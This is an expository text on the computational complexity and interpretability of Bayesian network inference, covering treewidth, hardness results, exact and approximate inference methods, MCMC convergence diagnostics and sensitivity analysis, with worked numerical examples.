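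In *Bucket elimination*, Dechter (1996) gives a procedure for exact inference in any network. We choose an order for removing the variables. For each variable, we multiply all the tables that include it, sum the variable out, and put the resulting table back with the rest. The answer is exact whatever order we choose. Dechter reports that a student programmed the version for posteriors within a few weeks of first seeing it. The algorithm is therefore very transparent, in the sense that people know what it does and why it is right.

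The intermediate numbers can be harder to interpret. In the pump example, each has a clear meaning, such as the probability that the pump works on day 2. But in a network with arrows A → B → C → D and A → D, removing A first gives a table over B, C and D. Its entries look like probabilities of B and D given C, but they aren't, because this step leaves out C's own table, which links C to B. A person following the calculation would have to carry these numbers forward without a plain description of them, even though every number the modeller entered has one.

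### Treewidth

The amount of computation elimination needs depends mostly on the size of the largest table it builds. For the pump, no table covers more than two days. Other networks can require larger tables, because removing a variable puts all the variables it shared a table with into one new table.

The order in which we remove variables can greatly affect how large the tables get. Suppose a disease has 20 symptoms, each of which depends only on the disease. If we remove the symptoms first, no table covers more than two variables. If we remove the disease first, we must multiply all the tables together, and the product covers 21 variables.

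*Treewidth* measures how much work elimination takes under the best possible order. For each order, we count the variables in the largest table that elimination builds. The treewidth is the smallest such count, minus one. The pump and the disease network both have a treewidth of 1, as does any connected network of two or more variables in which no node has more than one parent. If a network has a treewidth of 20, every order has a step that involves a table over at least 21 variables. If each variable has two values, that table has at least 2²¹ = 2,097,152 entries. A program can avoid storing all of them at once, but it still has to calculate them. A person who spent ten seconds on each entry, without stopping, would need about eight months for that one step.

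A node with 20 parents makes the treewidth at least 20, because its table covers 21 variables. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) report in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that network engineers commonly follow the rule of thumb that every variable should have few parents. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee a low treewidth. In a 20 by 20 grid of true-or-false variables, with arrows pointing right and down, no node has more than two parents and no table needs more than four numbers. The whole model takes 1,521 numbers, which would fit on a few pages, but its treewidth is still at least 20 because the many loops in the grid force elimination to track a whole row of variables at once. Darwiche mentions networks of this kind for restoring noisy images, where each pixel depends on its neighbours and even a modest image is usually too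 much for methods that need more computation as treewidth grows.

Observing a variable can make inference easier. In Dechter's six-variable example, observing one well-placed variable breaks the loops, so the rest of the calculation works as it would on a tree. Two questions about the same network can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, and a person can't always see this from the diagram. Finding the best order for the calculation may be hard even for a computer. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* lists finding that order as an NP-hard problem, citing a 1987 proof by Arnborg and colleagues.

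### The hardness theorems

Another method might handle the grid better than variable elimination does, but several theorems limit how much better.

The proofs start by turning logic into networks. A lecture from the University of Illinois uses this formula:

(X or Y or Z) and (X or not-Y or not-Z) and (X or W or Y)

The network has a node for each of the four letters, each true with probability 0.5. Each bracket gets a node whose table encodes "or", and further nodes combine the brackets with tables that encode "and". The last node is true exactly when the whole formula is true, so its probability of being true is above zero exactly when some choice of values for the letters satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a choice exists for formulas of this form, of any length, is called *3SAT*, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. An algorithm that did exact inference quickly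 on every Bayesian network would also solve 3SAT quickly.

Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard. Suermondt and Cooper, in *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*, explain that this result applies when the type of network is unrestricted and findings are allowed on any set of nodes. They also note that some classes of network are much easier.

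Exact inference does more than 3SAT requires. Of the 16 ways to assign values to the four letters, 11 satisfy the formula, so the last node has a probability of 11/16, or 0.6875. Calculating this probability therefore also gives the number of solutions, and counting solutions seems to be much harder than finding out whether any exist. Problems at least as hard as all such counting problems are *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp-P hard"). In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, Roth (1996) showed that inference in Bayesian networks is #P-hard, and that counting remains intractable for some very restricted formulas, including ones that never use "not".

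Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that even approximating a posterior probability to within a fixed error is NP-hard for any error below 0.5. We can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 without looking at the network, by answering 0.5 to every question.

We can see why in the formula network by entering the finding that the formula is true and estimating the posterior of X. If every solution has X true, the posterior is 1, so an estimate with an error below 0.5 must be above 0.5. If every solution has X false, the posterior is 0 and the estimate must be below 0.5. If there are solutions of both kinds, either value works. We can therefore set X to true if the estimate is above 0.5 and to false otherwise, enter that as another finding, and go on to Y. After one estimate per letter we have a complete assignment, which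 is easy to check. If the formula has a solution, this procedure finds one, so even a crude approximation would solve 3SAT if it were fast and its error always stayed below 0.5.

Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that Dagum and Luby also ruled out a guaranteed *relative* error, meaning an estimate within some factor of the true posterior. Fast randomized algorithms that succeed only with high probability can't achieve this either, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized solution, which complexity theorists doubt.

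None of these results mentions treewidth. Researchers already knew that a close relative of variable elimination takes time proportional to the size of the network as long as the treewidth stays below a fixed limit. Kwisthout and colleagues asked whether an efficient algorithm *needs* such a limit. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving 3SAT with n letters takes at least cⁿ steps for some constant c greater than 1. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under it, they proved that no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can decide whether a posterior is above zero in time

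f(G) × ‖B‖^o(tw / log tw)

Here ‖B‖ is the size of the network, G is its graph after we join each node's parents to one another and drop the arrowheads, tw is the treewidth, and f can be any computable function of G. The little-o means that the exponent grows more slowly than tw / log tw. The exponent needed must grow nearly in proportion to the treewidth, so no single polynomial can bound the running time for all networks.

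The proof translates constraint satisfaction, another hard problem, into Bayesian networks while adding at most three to the treewidth. It uses no findings, so inference is hard even without them.

The word "arbitrary" matters because, as Kwisthout and colleagues point out, an algorithm might still run quickly on a graph with large treewidth by using some special feature of the graph. They left open whether such features exist. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008) reported a broader result for a related family of models with undirected graphs. Under assumptions about graphs and complexity, they found exact inference intractable in every class of graphs with unbounded treewidth. They too considered the worst numbers that someone could attach to the graph.

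### What the theorems mean for one network

These theorems are about what happens across all networks as size increases, so we can't use them to predict how long inference will take on a particular network with a fixed number of variables and fixed tables. In their tutorial *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout and de Campos (2015) stress that NP-hardness means only that no polynomial-time algorithm works for *all* instances (assuming P ≠ NP).

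For a particular network, it is more useful to pick an elimination order and compute the size of the largest table, which a program can do before it multiplies anything. If that table is small, exact inference will be quick for a computer, whatever the theorems imply about other networks. If it is large, exact inference may still be quick, because there may be a better order or the tables may contain regularities that a cleverer algorithm can use. In the extreme case, if all the rows in each table of the grid were identical, no variable would affect any other, so the posterior for every unobserved variable would equal its prior and a person could read it off the table.

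Exact algorithms can also use regularities in real networks, such as zeros and ones in the tables and independences that hold only for certain values of a variable. Algorithms that do this have solved some networks of very high treewidth exactly, including networks for locating genes on chromosomes. Darwiche recounts that in the mid-1990s, before these algorithms appeared, many researchers came to believe that the computation needed for exact inference had to be exponential in treewidth. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022), however, still treat treewidth as the determining factor in exact algorithms in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference*, and their results suggest that the large demand for memory is probably unavoidable.

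Probabilities of zero and one also let a network imitate a logical formula. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a fast randomized approximation for networks without extreme probabilities. Huggins gives the condition in terms of a ratio, which is each value's highest probability in its variable's table divided by its lowest. The largest of these ratios must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network.

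A network that is easy for a computer can still be impractical for a person to work through. With 100 true-or-false variables and a treewidth of 5, elimination may need up to about 6,400 table entries. A computer calculates them almost instantly, but a person taking ten seconds for each would need around 18 hours and would probably make mistakes. Small treewidth therefore doesn't guarantee simulatability. A person can usually follow a large network only if its calculation has some simpler form.

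### Naive Bayes

Naive Bayes, in which the class variable is the only parent of every feature, has such a form. If the class variable is whether a patient has a certain disease, the *likelihood ratio* of each finding is its probability if the patient has the disease divided by its probability if the patient doesn't. The posterior odds of disease are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratios of all the findings.

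For example, suppose a disease has a prior probability of 0.01 and three findings have likelihood ratios of 10, 5 and 0.5. The prior odds are 0.01 / 0.99, or 1 to 99. The ratios multiply to 25, so the posterior odds are 25 to 99, and the posterior probability is 25 / 124 = 0.202.

If we take logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. In base 10:

| | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
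| Prior of 0.01 | −1.996 |
| Finding with ratio 10 | +1.000 |
| Finding with ratio 5 | +0.699 |
| Finding with ratio 0.5 | −0.301 |
| Total | −0.598 |

A total of −0.598 corresponds to odds of 0.2525, which is again a probability of 0.202. Each finding contributes the same amount whatever the other findings are, so a doctor could keep the contributions on a card and add up those that apply. Unobserved features contribute nothing, so a model with 500 features is no harder to use than one with 20 if the doctor has made the same ten observations in both.

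This also rules out the surprises of the previous section, since no finding can reverse the direction of another, and the doctor can say exactly how much each one mattered. But equal steps in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.092 and a probability of 0.5 to 0.909.

This simplicity limits what the model can express. If two tests measure nearly the same thing, naive Bayes counts them as separate evidence. With a single class variable, it also has no natural way to represent a patient who has several diseases at once.

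### Several diseases at once

In the late 1980s, researchers at Stanford converted Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a large medical expert system, into a two-layer Bayesian network. The upper layer held over 600 diseases, each present or absent independently of the others, and the lower layer held the findings they could cause. Every finding had a noisy-OR table, so a doctor could understand each number separately, as the probability that a given disease on its own causes a given finding.

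There are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations of 600 diseases, too many to check. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (Heckerman, 1989) presents Quickscore, an algorithm that avoids checking them all. Its running time depends on whether the findings are present or absent.

An absent finding is easy to handle. It means that every disease was either not there or failed to cause the finding, and in a noisy-OR these are separate matters for each disease. With two diseases that each have a prior of 0.1 and each cause the finding with probability 0.9, the probability that the finding is absent is

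(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) × (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.8281

There is one factor per disease, so 600 diseases need 600 factors. If several findings are absent, the factors change but their number doesn't.

A present finding doesn't split up in this way, because any of the diseases could have caused it. Quickscore therefore calculates presence from absence. For two findings that are both present:

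P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

If the same two diseases cause the second finding with the same probabilities, this gives 1 − 0.8281 − 0.8281 + 0.8118 = 0.1556. With three present findings, the sum has eight terms, one for each subset of the findings. Each additional present finding doubles the number of terms, so ten findings need 1,024 terms and 20 need 1,048,576. In a network with 600 diseases, each term is a product of up to 600 factors. To get the posterior for a disease, Quickscore calculates the sum again with that disease's prior set to 1, multiplies by the true prior, and divides by the original sum.

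Each of the million terms is the probability that a particular set of findings is absent, so its meaning is clear. But the terms alternate between plus and minus and largely cancel, so a person can't estimate the total from a few of them. The model and its calculation are almost fully decomposable, but a person still can't work out the answer by hand.

Computing time grew in the same way. On a Macintosh II, Heckerman could typically score nine present findings in under a minute. Of the 400 test cases in the QMR team's library, which contained only present findings, just a quarter took 15 minutes or less. Henrion (1991), in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, put the time for 12 findings at about ten minutes on a similar machine. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (1993) describes Quickscore as efficient for up to 15 findings, but its test cases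 had many more. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more findings in the same time.

A fundamentally better algorithm for all such networks is unlikely. Kwisthout and de Campos show that exact inference is hard in two-layer networks even when the lower nodes are plain ORs with no noise. Their argument uses Roth's formulas without "not". Each clause becomes a finding, the variables in the clause become that finding's possible causes, and the probability that all the findings are present gives the number of solutions.

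Doctors using this network would therefore find some patients far easier to reason about than others. The probability of the findings is a single product when 20 findings are absent, but a sum of about a million terms when 20 are present, even though the graph and the tables are the same.

### Small models with long calculations

Lipton suggests that simulatability might depend either on a model's size or on the work needed for one answer, and the choice between them makes a large difference here. Below, a network's size is how many separate numbers someone has to supply for it, and the tree's size is how many questions it contains.

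| Model | Size | Work for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, ten levels | 1,023 questions | 10 questions |
| Pump over 20 days | 39 numbers | 19 small steps |
| Naive Bayes, 20 findings | 41 numbers | 20 additions |
| Grid of 20 by 20 variables | 1,521 numbers | At least one table of 2,097,152 entries |
| Noisy-OR, 600 diseases, 20 present findings | At most 12,600 numbers | Sums of 1,048,576 terms |

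The decision tree and the grid are similar in size, and a patient reader could check either in a day or two. The reader could use the tree immediately, but calculating a typical posterior from the grid by hand, using elimination, would take more than a lifetime of evening work.

Computing the answers in advance can trade one sort of difficulty for the other. Someone could run Quickscore for every combination of 20 findings and store the posteriors for one disease in a decision tree. The tree would have 1,048,575 questions, but a doctor would need to answer only 20 of them to get the model's output, and could do so without a computer by using a very long printed copy. But the doctor would lose the meaning of the parts. A doctor who disagrees with the network's probability that a disease causes a cough can find that number and change it, whereas in the tree the same number has gone into a great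 many of the stored posteriors and can't be read from any of them.

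## What is known about an approximate inference algorithm and about a single run

When variable elimination would need tables too large for a computer, inference software has to approximate. Most approximate inference software uses loopy belief propagation, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) or variational inference. The rules of all three are short, and mathematicians have proved a good deal about them. But the theorems mostly apply to certain kinds of network, or to what happens after unlimited time, while a user has one network and one finite run.

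### Belief propagation

Belief propagation passes messages along the links of a network. Each message is a small table about one variable that summarizes everything on the far side of the link. If the links form no loops, ignoring the direction of the arrows, the messages stop changing once they have crossed the network, and the posteriors are exact. On the chain of pump days in the previous section, the messages are the same numbers that variable elimination calculates.

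People also apply these rules to networks with loops, and the method is then called *loopy*. Suppose three valves are each equally likely to be open or shut. An engineer compares every pair with a test that correctly reports "same" or "different" 95 percent of the time, and all three tests report "same". A sensor on the first valve then gives a reading that is twice as likely if the valve is open as if it is shut. The comparisons favour neither open nor shut, so the correct posterior probability that the first valve is open depends only on the sensor reading and is 2/3, or 0.667.

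Belief propagation carries the sensor reading from the first valve to the second, on to the third and back to the first, and also in the opposite direction. Each returning message has odds of 1.64 to 1 in favour of open, and the algorithm multiplies it in as if it were new evidence. After one trip in each direction, the odds are 2 × 1.64 × 1.64 = 5.4, a probability of 0.84. The probability settles at 0.957. If the engineer had not compared the second and third valves, there would be no loop and the answer would be exactly 0.667.

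This error can't be detected from the run, since the messages converged and each follows from the others by the rule. For a single loop of true-or-false variables with no zeros in the tables, the messages provably converge to an answer on the correct side of 0.5, as they do here. With several loops, the messages may oscillate forever or settle on different answers from different starting values. Even when they settle, no general theorem gives a useful limit on the error. Engineers still rely on the method to decode error-correcting codes, where it usually works very well.

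### Gibbs sampling

MCMC starts from a complete assignment of values to the variables and repeatedly changes it at random. The rule for changing it ensures that, in the long run, the sampler visits each assignment in proportion to its posterior probability. If a fault is present in 30 percent of the visited assignments, the estimated posterior probability of a fault is 0.30.

The simplest version for a Bayesian network is *Gibbs sampling*:

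1. Enter the findings and give every other variable a starting value.
2. Pick an unobserved variable and calculate its probability given the current values of all the others. This takes only its own table and the tables of its children.
3. Draw a new value for it with that probability.
4. Do the same for each of the other unobserved variables, which completes one *sweep*. Record the state and start again.

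Suppose two variables, A and B, can each be 0 or 1. They agree with probability 0.999, and each is 1 half the time, so the correct answer for P(A = 1) is 0.5. Each update sets one variable to the other's value with probability 0.999 and to the opposite value with probability 0.001. With two updates per sweep, the pair switches between both 0 and both 1 about once in 500 sweeps. If both variables start at the same value, the probability that neither changes during a run of 100 sweeps is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. The run's estimate of P(A = 1) is then 0 if both started at 0, and 1 if both started at 1.

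A reader can check every rule in this sampler, and the long-run guarantee holds. After t sweeps, B has its starting value with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.996ᵗ, which is 0.835 after 100 sweeps and 0.509 after 1,000. An accurate average takes much longer, because successive states are nearly always the same. A run of 100,000 sweeps is only as precise as about 200 independent draws, which gives a standard error of 0.035. We can calculate these figures because there are only two variables. In a realistic model, we usually don't know the number that replaces 0.996.

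*Sampling the Funnel* (Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, 2026), a survey of samplers, explains that averages over a run are guaranteed to converge to the correct values if two conditions hold. Each step must leave the posterior unchanged, and the chain must be able to reach every part of the posterior without falling into a fixed cycle. If A and B *always* agreed, Gibbs sampling would break the second condition because it would never move.

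Writing the model differently can fix the slow version. If E records whether B agrees with A, the sampler can draw A and E instead of A and B. A is then a fair coin and E is true with probability 0.999, independently of A, so every sweep gives an independent draw and 100 sweeps give a standard error of 0.05. But if B is then observed to be 1, A and E determine each other and the new sampler can never leave its starting state. The original sampler would now work perfectly, since it would draw A directly from its posterior. Both forms express the same model and are equally easy to read, but which one works depends on what is observed.

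### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Many probabilistic programs have continuous parameters. Stan, a widely used probabilistic programming system, samples them with a form of *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*. We can picture the posterior as a landscape with the most probable values at the bottoms of valleys. The algorithm gives a ball a random push, uses the slope of the ground to simulate its path in small steps, and proposes its end point as the next state. A perfect simulation would conserve the ball's energy, but the real one changes it by an error ΔH. The algorithm accepts the proposal with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)) and otherwise keeps the current state.

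Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida explain that this last step preserves the correct long-run distribution for any step size, so numerical errors only slow convergence. They also report that, in an idealized case with D parameters, moving a fixed distance in every parameter takes work proportional to D² with small random steps and D^(5/4) with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Models of grouped data, such as patients within hospitals, often have a posterior shaped like a funnel. If the hospitals may differ a lot, their effects can take a wide range of values. If they hardly differ, the effects must lie close together, in a narrow neck. A sampler with steps small enough for the neck is inefficient in the wide part, and one with larger steps fails in the neck. According to Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, a chain that never enters the neck can still look well mixed in the usual plots. The standard remedy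 is to rewrite each effect as an overall mean plus a scaled deviation, much as we replaced B with E. As with A and B, neither version is always better, because strong data about the individual groups create a funnel in the new coordinates.

This sampler provides a warning that simpler ones lack. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) explains that fixed steps follow the path poorly where the posterior curves sharply, and the simulation no longer conserves energy. Stan reports the worst cases as *divergent transitions*, which often point to a region that the chain has not explored properly. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) notes that the warning sometimes misses real problems and sometimes appears when there are none.

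### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The user or the software chooses a family of simple distributions, often one that treats the variables as independent, and an optimizer searches the family for the distribution closest to the posterior. The usual measure of distance from an approximation q to the posterior p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q × log(q / p) over all states.

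For A and B, this goes wrong even if the optimizer works perfectly. Unless it starts at exactly 0.5, it ends at P(A = 1) = 0.999 or 0.001, with a divergence of 0.69. The independent distribution with the correct value of 0.5 for both variables has a divergence of 2.76. Its divergence is higher because it gives half its probability to states in which A and B disagree, which are almost impossible under the model. The best available approximation therefore gives the wrong probability for A, and more computing time can't improve it.

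| Method | Result for P(A = 1), where 0.5 is correct | Effect of a longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation | 0.5, exact because there is no loop | None needed |
| Gibbs sampling, 100 sweeps | 0 or 1 in at least 82 percent of runs | Approaches 0.5 |
| Variational inference with independent variables | 0.999 or 0.001 | None |

If the algorithm updates one variable's distribution at a time to its best value, each update provably never increases the divergence. The software can't normally calculate the divergence, because that would require the probability of the findings, which is as hard to compute as the posterior, so it tracks a score that differs from the divergence by an unknown constant. The user can see that the score has stopped improving, but not how far the approximation still is from the posterior.

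### Comparing several chains

To check an MCMC run, people usually start several chains in different places and see whether they agree. The most common measure of agreement is R-hat. The formula in Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, can be rearranged as

R-hat² = 1 − 1/k + V / W

where k is the number of states in each chain, V is the variance of the chains' averages, and W is the average variance within a chain. If the chains have nearly the same average, R-hat is close to 1. Users often require a value below 1.01.

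Suppose a posterior has two equal humps centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and chains can't cross between them. If two of four chains settle in each hump, V is 12, W is 1 and R-hat is about 3.6, so the user knows something is wrong. If all four settle in the same hump, R-hat is about 1. With random starts that are equally likely to lead to either hump, this happens one time in eight.

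Matsui Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, ran a test of this kind with four chains that started in the same hump and took 20,000 steps each. Every chain missed half of the posterior, but R-hat never exceeded 1.0023 in 30 repetitions. The effective sample size, which estimates how many independent draws the run is equivalent to, never fell below 4,858, and users may accept as few as 200.

More chains from more varied starting points make this less likely, but how many are enough depends on the posterior. If a hump attracts one start in 20, all eight of a user's chains will miss it about 66 percent of the time. The formula is also limited because V compares only the chains' averages. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) showed in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that the traditional R-hat fails when chains differ in spread or have heavy tails, and proposed a rank-based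 version that fixes both problems.

A high R-hat can also mean several things. *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) calculates R-hat for each pair of chains and links those that agree. Two separate clusters suggest two humps in the posterior, each explored by several chains. An isolated chain may have found its own hump or may simply have failed. With eight chains and three equally likely humps, the paper's formula gives an average of 0.47 isolated chains even when every chain explores its hump well. If all the chains are linked, the graph doesn't show whether they explored the whole posterior or only one hump.

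### Limits on any set of checks

Matsui Smola proved that no finite list of such checks can establish convergence. Suppose a user checks m averages, and we divide the range of possible states into m + 2 regions and move probability between them. Keeping the total at one and the m averages unchanged gives m + 1 linear equations with m + 2 unknowns. These equations always have a solution in which some probability moves, so a wrong distribution can pass every check exactly.

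The proof then uses a chain that starts from this wrong distribution and, at each step, either stays put or takes a fresh draw from the posterior. The chain converges, but at every finite time its distribution is still wrong and still passes every check. The starting distribution is contrived, so the theorem doesn't imply that such failures are common. But it does imply that a guarantee requires information that the checks can't provide, such as a limit on how wrong the starting distribution could have been.

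Brown reaches a similar conclusion for a sampler that draws all its proposals from one fixed distribution. If an important region is so hard to reach that no proposal lands there during the run, the run is identical to one for a different posterior that gives the region almost no probability. If the second run correctly passes a diagnostic, the first must pass it too. Brown proves that in such cases, the probability that the chains pass the R-hat check while every chain's average is wrong by a fixed amount approaches one as the problem grows.

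A user who can read a sampler's rules as well as its output still can't, in general, work out how long to run it. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) considers a diagnostic that is given the complete update rule, the starting state and a correct upper limit on how long the chain takes to converge. The diagnostic has to distinguish a chain that is close to its target by some time t from one that is still far away at a given multiple of t. The paper proves that this is at least as hard as the problems in a class called SZK, which complexity theorists believe has no fast general solution. If the answer has to hold for every starting state, the problem is coNP-hard, which is probably harder still. These are worst-case results, and mathematicians have proved useful limits on convergence time for some particular chains.

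### Simulation-based calibration

*Simulation-based calibration* tests a model's code and the inference software together. The user draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from them, runs inference on those data, and records where the true value ranks among the posterior draws. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives an equivalent criterion, that a 90 percent interval should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) proposes a method that also corrects intervals that fail this test.

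This test would detect the error in the short Gibbs run. The true value of A is 1 in half the repetitions. If the sampler starts at 0 or 1 at random, it stays at the wrong value for all 100 sweeps in about 41 percent of the repetitions, and its estimate of the true value's probability is then zero.

Other errors can pass. Säilynoja and colleagues point out that software that ignores the data and returns the prior will pass if the user ranks only the parameters, but that also ranking the likelihood of the data reveals the fault. Opposite errors in different parts of the prior can also cancel out. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* adds that every parameter can pass on its own while the joint posterior is wrong.

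Results averaged over the prior may also be a poor guide to how well inference works on the data someone actually has. Säilynoja and colleagues tested the two ways of writing a model with 50 groups and five observations per group. Neither showed a calibration problem in 500 repetitions with parameters drawn from the prior. They then drew parameters from the posterior for a particular dataset, simulated further data, and ran inference on the old and new data together. In this test, the rewritten version failed when the groups differed a lot and the noise was small, and the original version failed when the groups differed little and the noise was large. Stan's warnings indicated the same problems, but not the direction or size of the errors.

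According to the paper, faulty inference is very unlikely to remain consistent as data are added, which it must do to pass this second test. A sampler that always settled in the same one of two humps would be an exception, because it would be doing correct inference for a model that rules out the other hump, and that model's posteriors are consistent too. The original test, which draws true values from the whole prior, could catch this error.

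### Functional, structural and run transparency

The philosopher Kathleen Creel offers a way to separate knowledge of an algorithm from knowledge of a run. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- *Structural transparency* is understanding how the code carries it out and produces the result.
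- *Run transparency* is knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data.

Creel argues that a system can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmologists knew which calculation two standard software packages were meant to perform, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's electronics and corrupt its data, and nobody could find that fault by reading the code.

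Variable elimination can have all three kinds of transparency. Its rule is known and gives the exact answer whatever order the variables are eliminated in, and a working program can be short. A run that finishes gives the correct posterior unless the code or hardware is faulty or rounding errors have built up. A user can also repeat the run with a different elimination order, and if the two answers differ, at least one is wrong.

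Gibbs sampling can have all three as well. The rule fits in a few lines, the code follows it closely, and the software can save every state and the random number generator's seed so that anyone can replay the run. But the complete record of 100 sweeps that never left 0 is 100 identical rows. If A and B were independent and each were 0 with probability 0.9999, the sampler would produce the same record about 98 percent of the time, so even a user who knows everything about the run can't tell from it whether the answer is right.

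Creel's scheme has no separate place for this gap, because it lies between the run and the posterior the user was trying to find. The gap fits better under algorithmic transparency. People fully understand what MCMC does and know that it converges to the right answer, but they know how good the answer from a finite run is only when someone has proved how quickly that particular chain converges.

### Whether elimination is transparent and sampling opaque

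Whether variable elimination is slower than belief propagation or MCMC depends on the network. In online discussions of how to explain Bayesian networks, some people call elimination transparent but slow, and the other two fast but opaque. In a network without loops, belief propagation and elimination do essentially the same arithmetic. For A and B, elimination takes one line, 0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.5, while Gibbs sampling needs 100,000 sweeps to get within a few hundredths of that value.

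The claim looks more plausible on the 20 by 20 grid from the previous section, where a Gibbs sweep takes 400 small updates, while elimination has to work through a table of more than two million entries. However, nobody knows in advance how many sweeps a good answer needs, and the hardness results for approximation apply to sampling too.

The word "opaque" fits the algorithms poorly. Most people could learn the Gibbs rule in a few minutes, and every state it records fully describes a possible situation, unlike some of elimination's intermediate tables. Elimination's advantage is that the user can trust a finished calculation, whereas loopy belief propagation can settle on 0.957 when the answer is 0.667. Elimination is much less helpful for explaining why a posterior came out as it did, since the effect of one finding may be spread across many of the tables.

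## Querying and checking a model too large to simulate by hand

People can use a computer to get a posterior they can't calculate themselves. As Muehlhauser noted in the MIRI post, we can at least ask even a very large Bayesian network "what it believes about X". His remark suggests a good reply to the complaint that people can't simulate large networks. They may not need to if software can answer all their queries and also prove some general statements about the answers.

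### Queries

A typical neural network trained to diagnose a disease from 20 test results only predicts the disease from the tests. A Bayesian network with the same 21 variables can give the posterior of any of them from findings on any of the others, so a doctor can reason from tests to disease, from disease to tests, or from one test to another. This is a form of access to the model, but it isn't simulatability, because the doctor receives the answer without working it out.

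The question must still be about something in the network. If no node corresponds to X, or the user picks the wrong one, the software will return a correct answer to a different question. Users can partly get around this by combining nodes. In *BayesL*, Nicoletti, Hahn and Stoelinga (2025) describe a query language for Bayesian networks that accepts compound events, such as a student getting less than a high grade *or* taking an easy course. Their program adds a temporary node that is true exactly when the compound event occurs, then runs ordinary inference. Users can also ask whether a posterior exceeds a threshold, whether the graph guarantees that two variables are independent, and what a posterior would be if one table entry were different.

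The largest network in the tests was MUNIN, which has 1,041 variables and helps diagnose nerve and muscle diseases. On a laptop, the program found the posterior for one variable in under a second. It took 152 seconds to find the most probable pair of values for two variables, and it ran out of memory when computing the most probable values of all the unobserved variables together. A user can therefore run many queries on a network of this size, but some queries that are easy to write are too hard for the software to compute.

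### Changing one number

Someone who doubts a table entry will want to know how much an answer depends on it. In the three-node alarm network, let p be the prior probability of a fault, and keep all the other numbers as they were in the first version of the alarm's table. Averaging over whether there was a surge, the alarm rings with probability 0.909 if there is a fault and 0.099 if there isn't. Once it has rung, the posterior probability of a fault is

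0.909p / (0.909p + 0.099(1 − p)) = 0.909p / (0.81p + 0.099)

| Prior probability of a fault | Posterior after the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.085 |
| 0.10 | 0.505 |
| 0.20 | 0.697 |

Posteriors in every Bayesian network depend on a single table entry x in this way, as a ratio of two linear functions:

posterior = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

This is because the probability of a complete state is a product of one entry from each table, so x is never multiplied by itself, and a sum of such products is linear in x. (If a variable has more than two values, the other entries in the same row have to shrink or grow in proportion so that the row still adds up to one.) Once software has found a, b, c and d, anyone with a calculator can work out the posterior for any value of x, so in this narrow respect a person can simulate even a very large network.

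The four constants hold for only one set of findings. If the operator also knows there was a surge, the posterior becomes 0.99p / (0.09p + 0.90). Doubling p from 0.10 to 0.20 then raises the posterior from 0.109 to 0.216, instead of from 0.505 to 0.697.

In *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, Chan and Darwiche (2011) reversed this analysis. Their program, SamIam, takes a posterior that an expert thinks is wrong and lists the changes to a single number that would correct it. Three runs of a suitable exact inference algorithm are enough to check every number in the network. The computation grows with treewidth as it does in ordinary inference, so the method doesn't help with networks too densely connected for exact inference.

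The researchers used SamIam on the fire alarm network that Darwiche also used. People are reported to be leaving the building, but there is no smoke. The network gave a probability of 0.50 that someone had tampered with the alarm, and the researchers wanted at least 0.65. SamIam found that they could reach this by either raising the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036 or lowering the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047. No change to a single number in the tables for fire, smoke, the alarm or people leaving would have been enough.

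In a second case there was smoke but no report, and the researchers wanted to raise the probability of a fire from 0.25 to at least 0.5. The program found five changes, including raising the prior probability of tampering to 0.80. The researchers rejected three of them as absurd, which they could do because they knew what each number meant, so the method relies on decomposability. They also warned that a change that corrects one posterior may make another wrong.

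### When single numbers matter

Going from 0.02 to 0.036 looks like a small change, but it moved a posterior by 0.15. Chan and Darwiche explained such cases with a theorem about odds. If someone changes an entry x for a true-or-false variable, then for any posterior y in any network,

|change in ln(odds of y)| ≤ |change in ln(odds of x)|

In the alarm network, raising p from 0.10 to 0.20 multiplies the prior odds of a fault by 2.25, from 1/9 to 1/4. The posterior odds after the alarm also rise by a factor of 2.25, the most the theorem allows.

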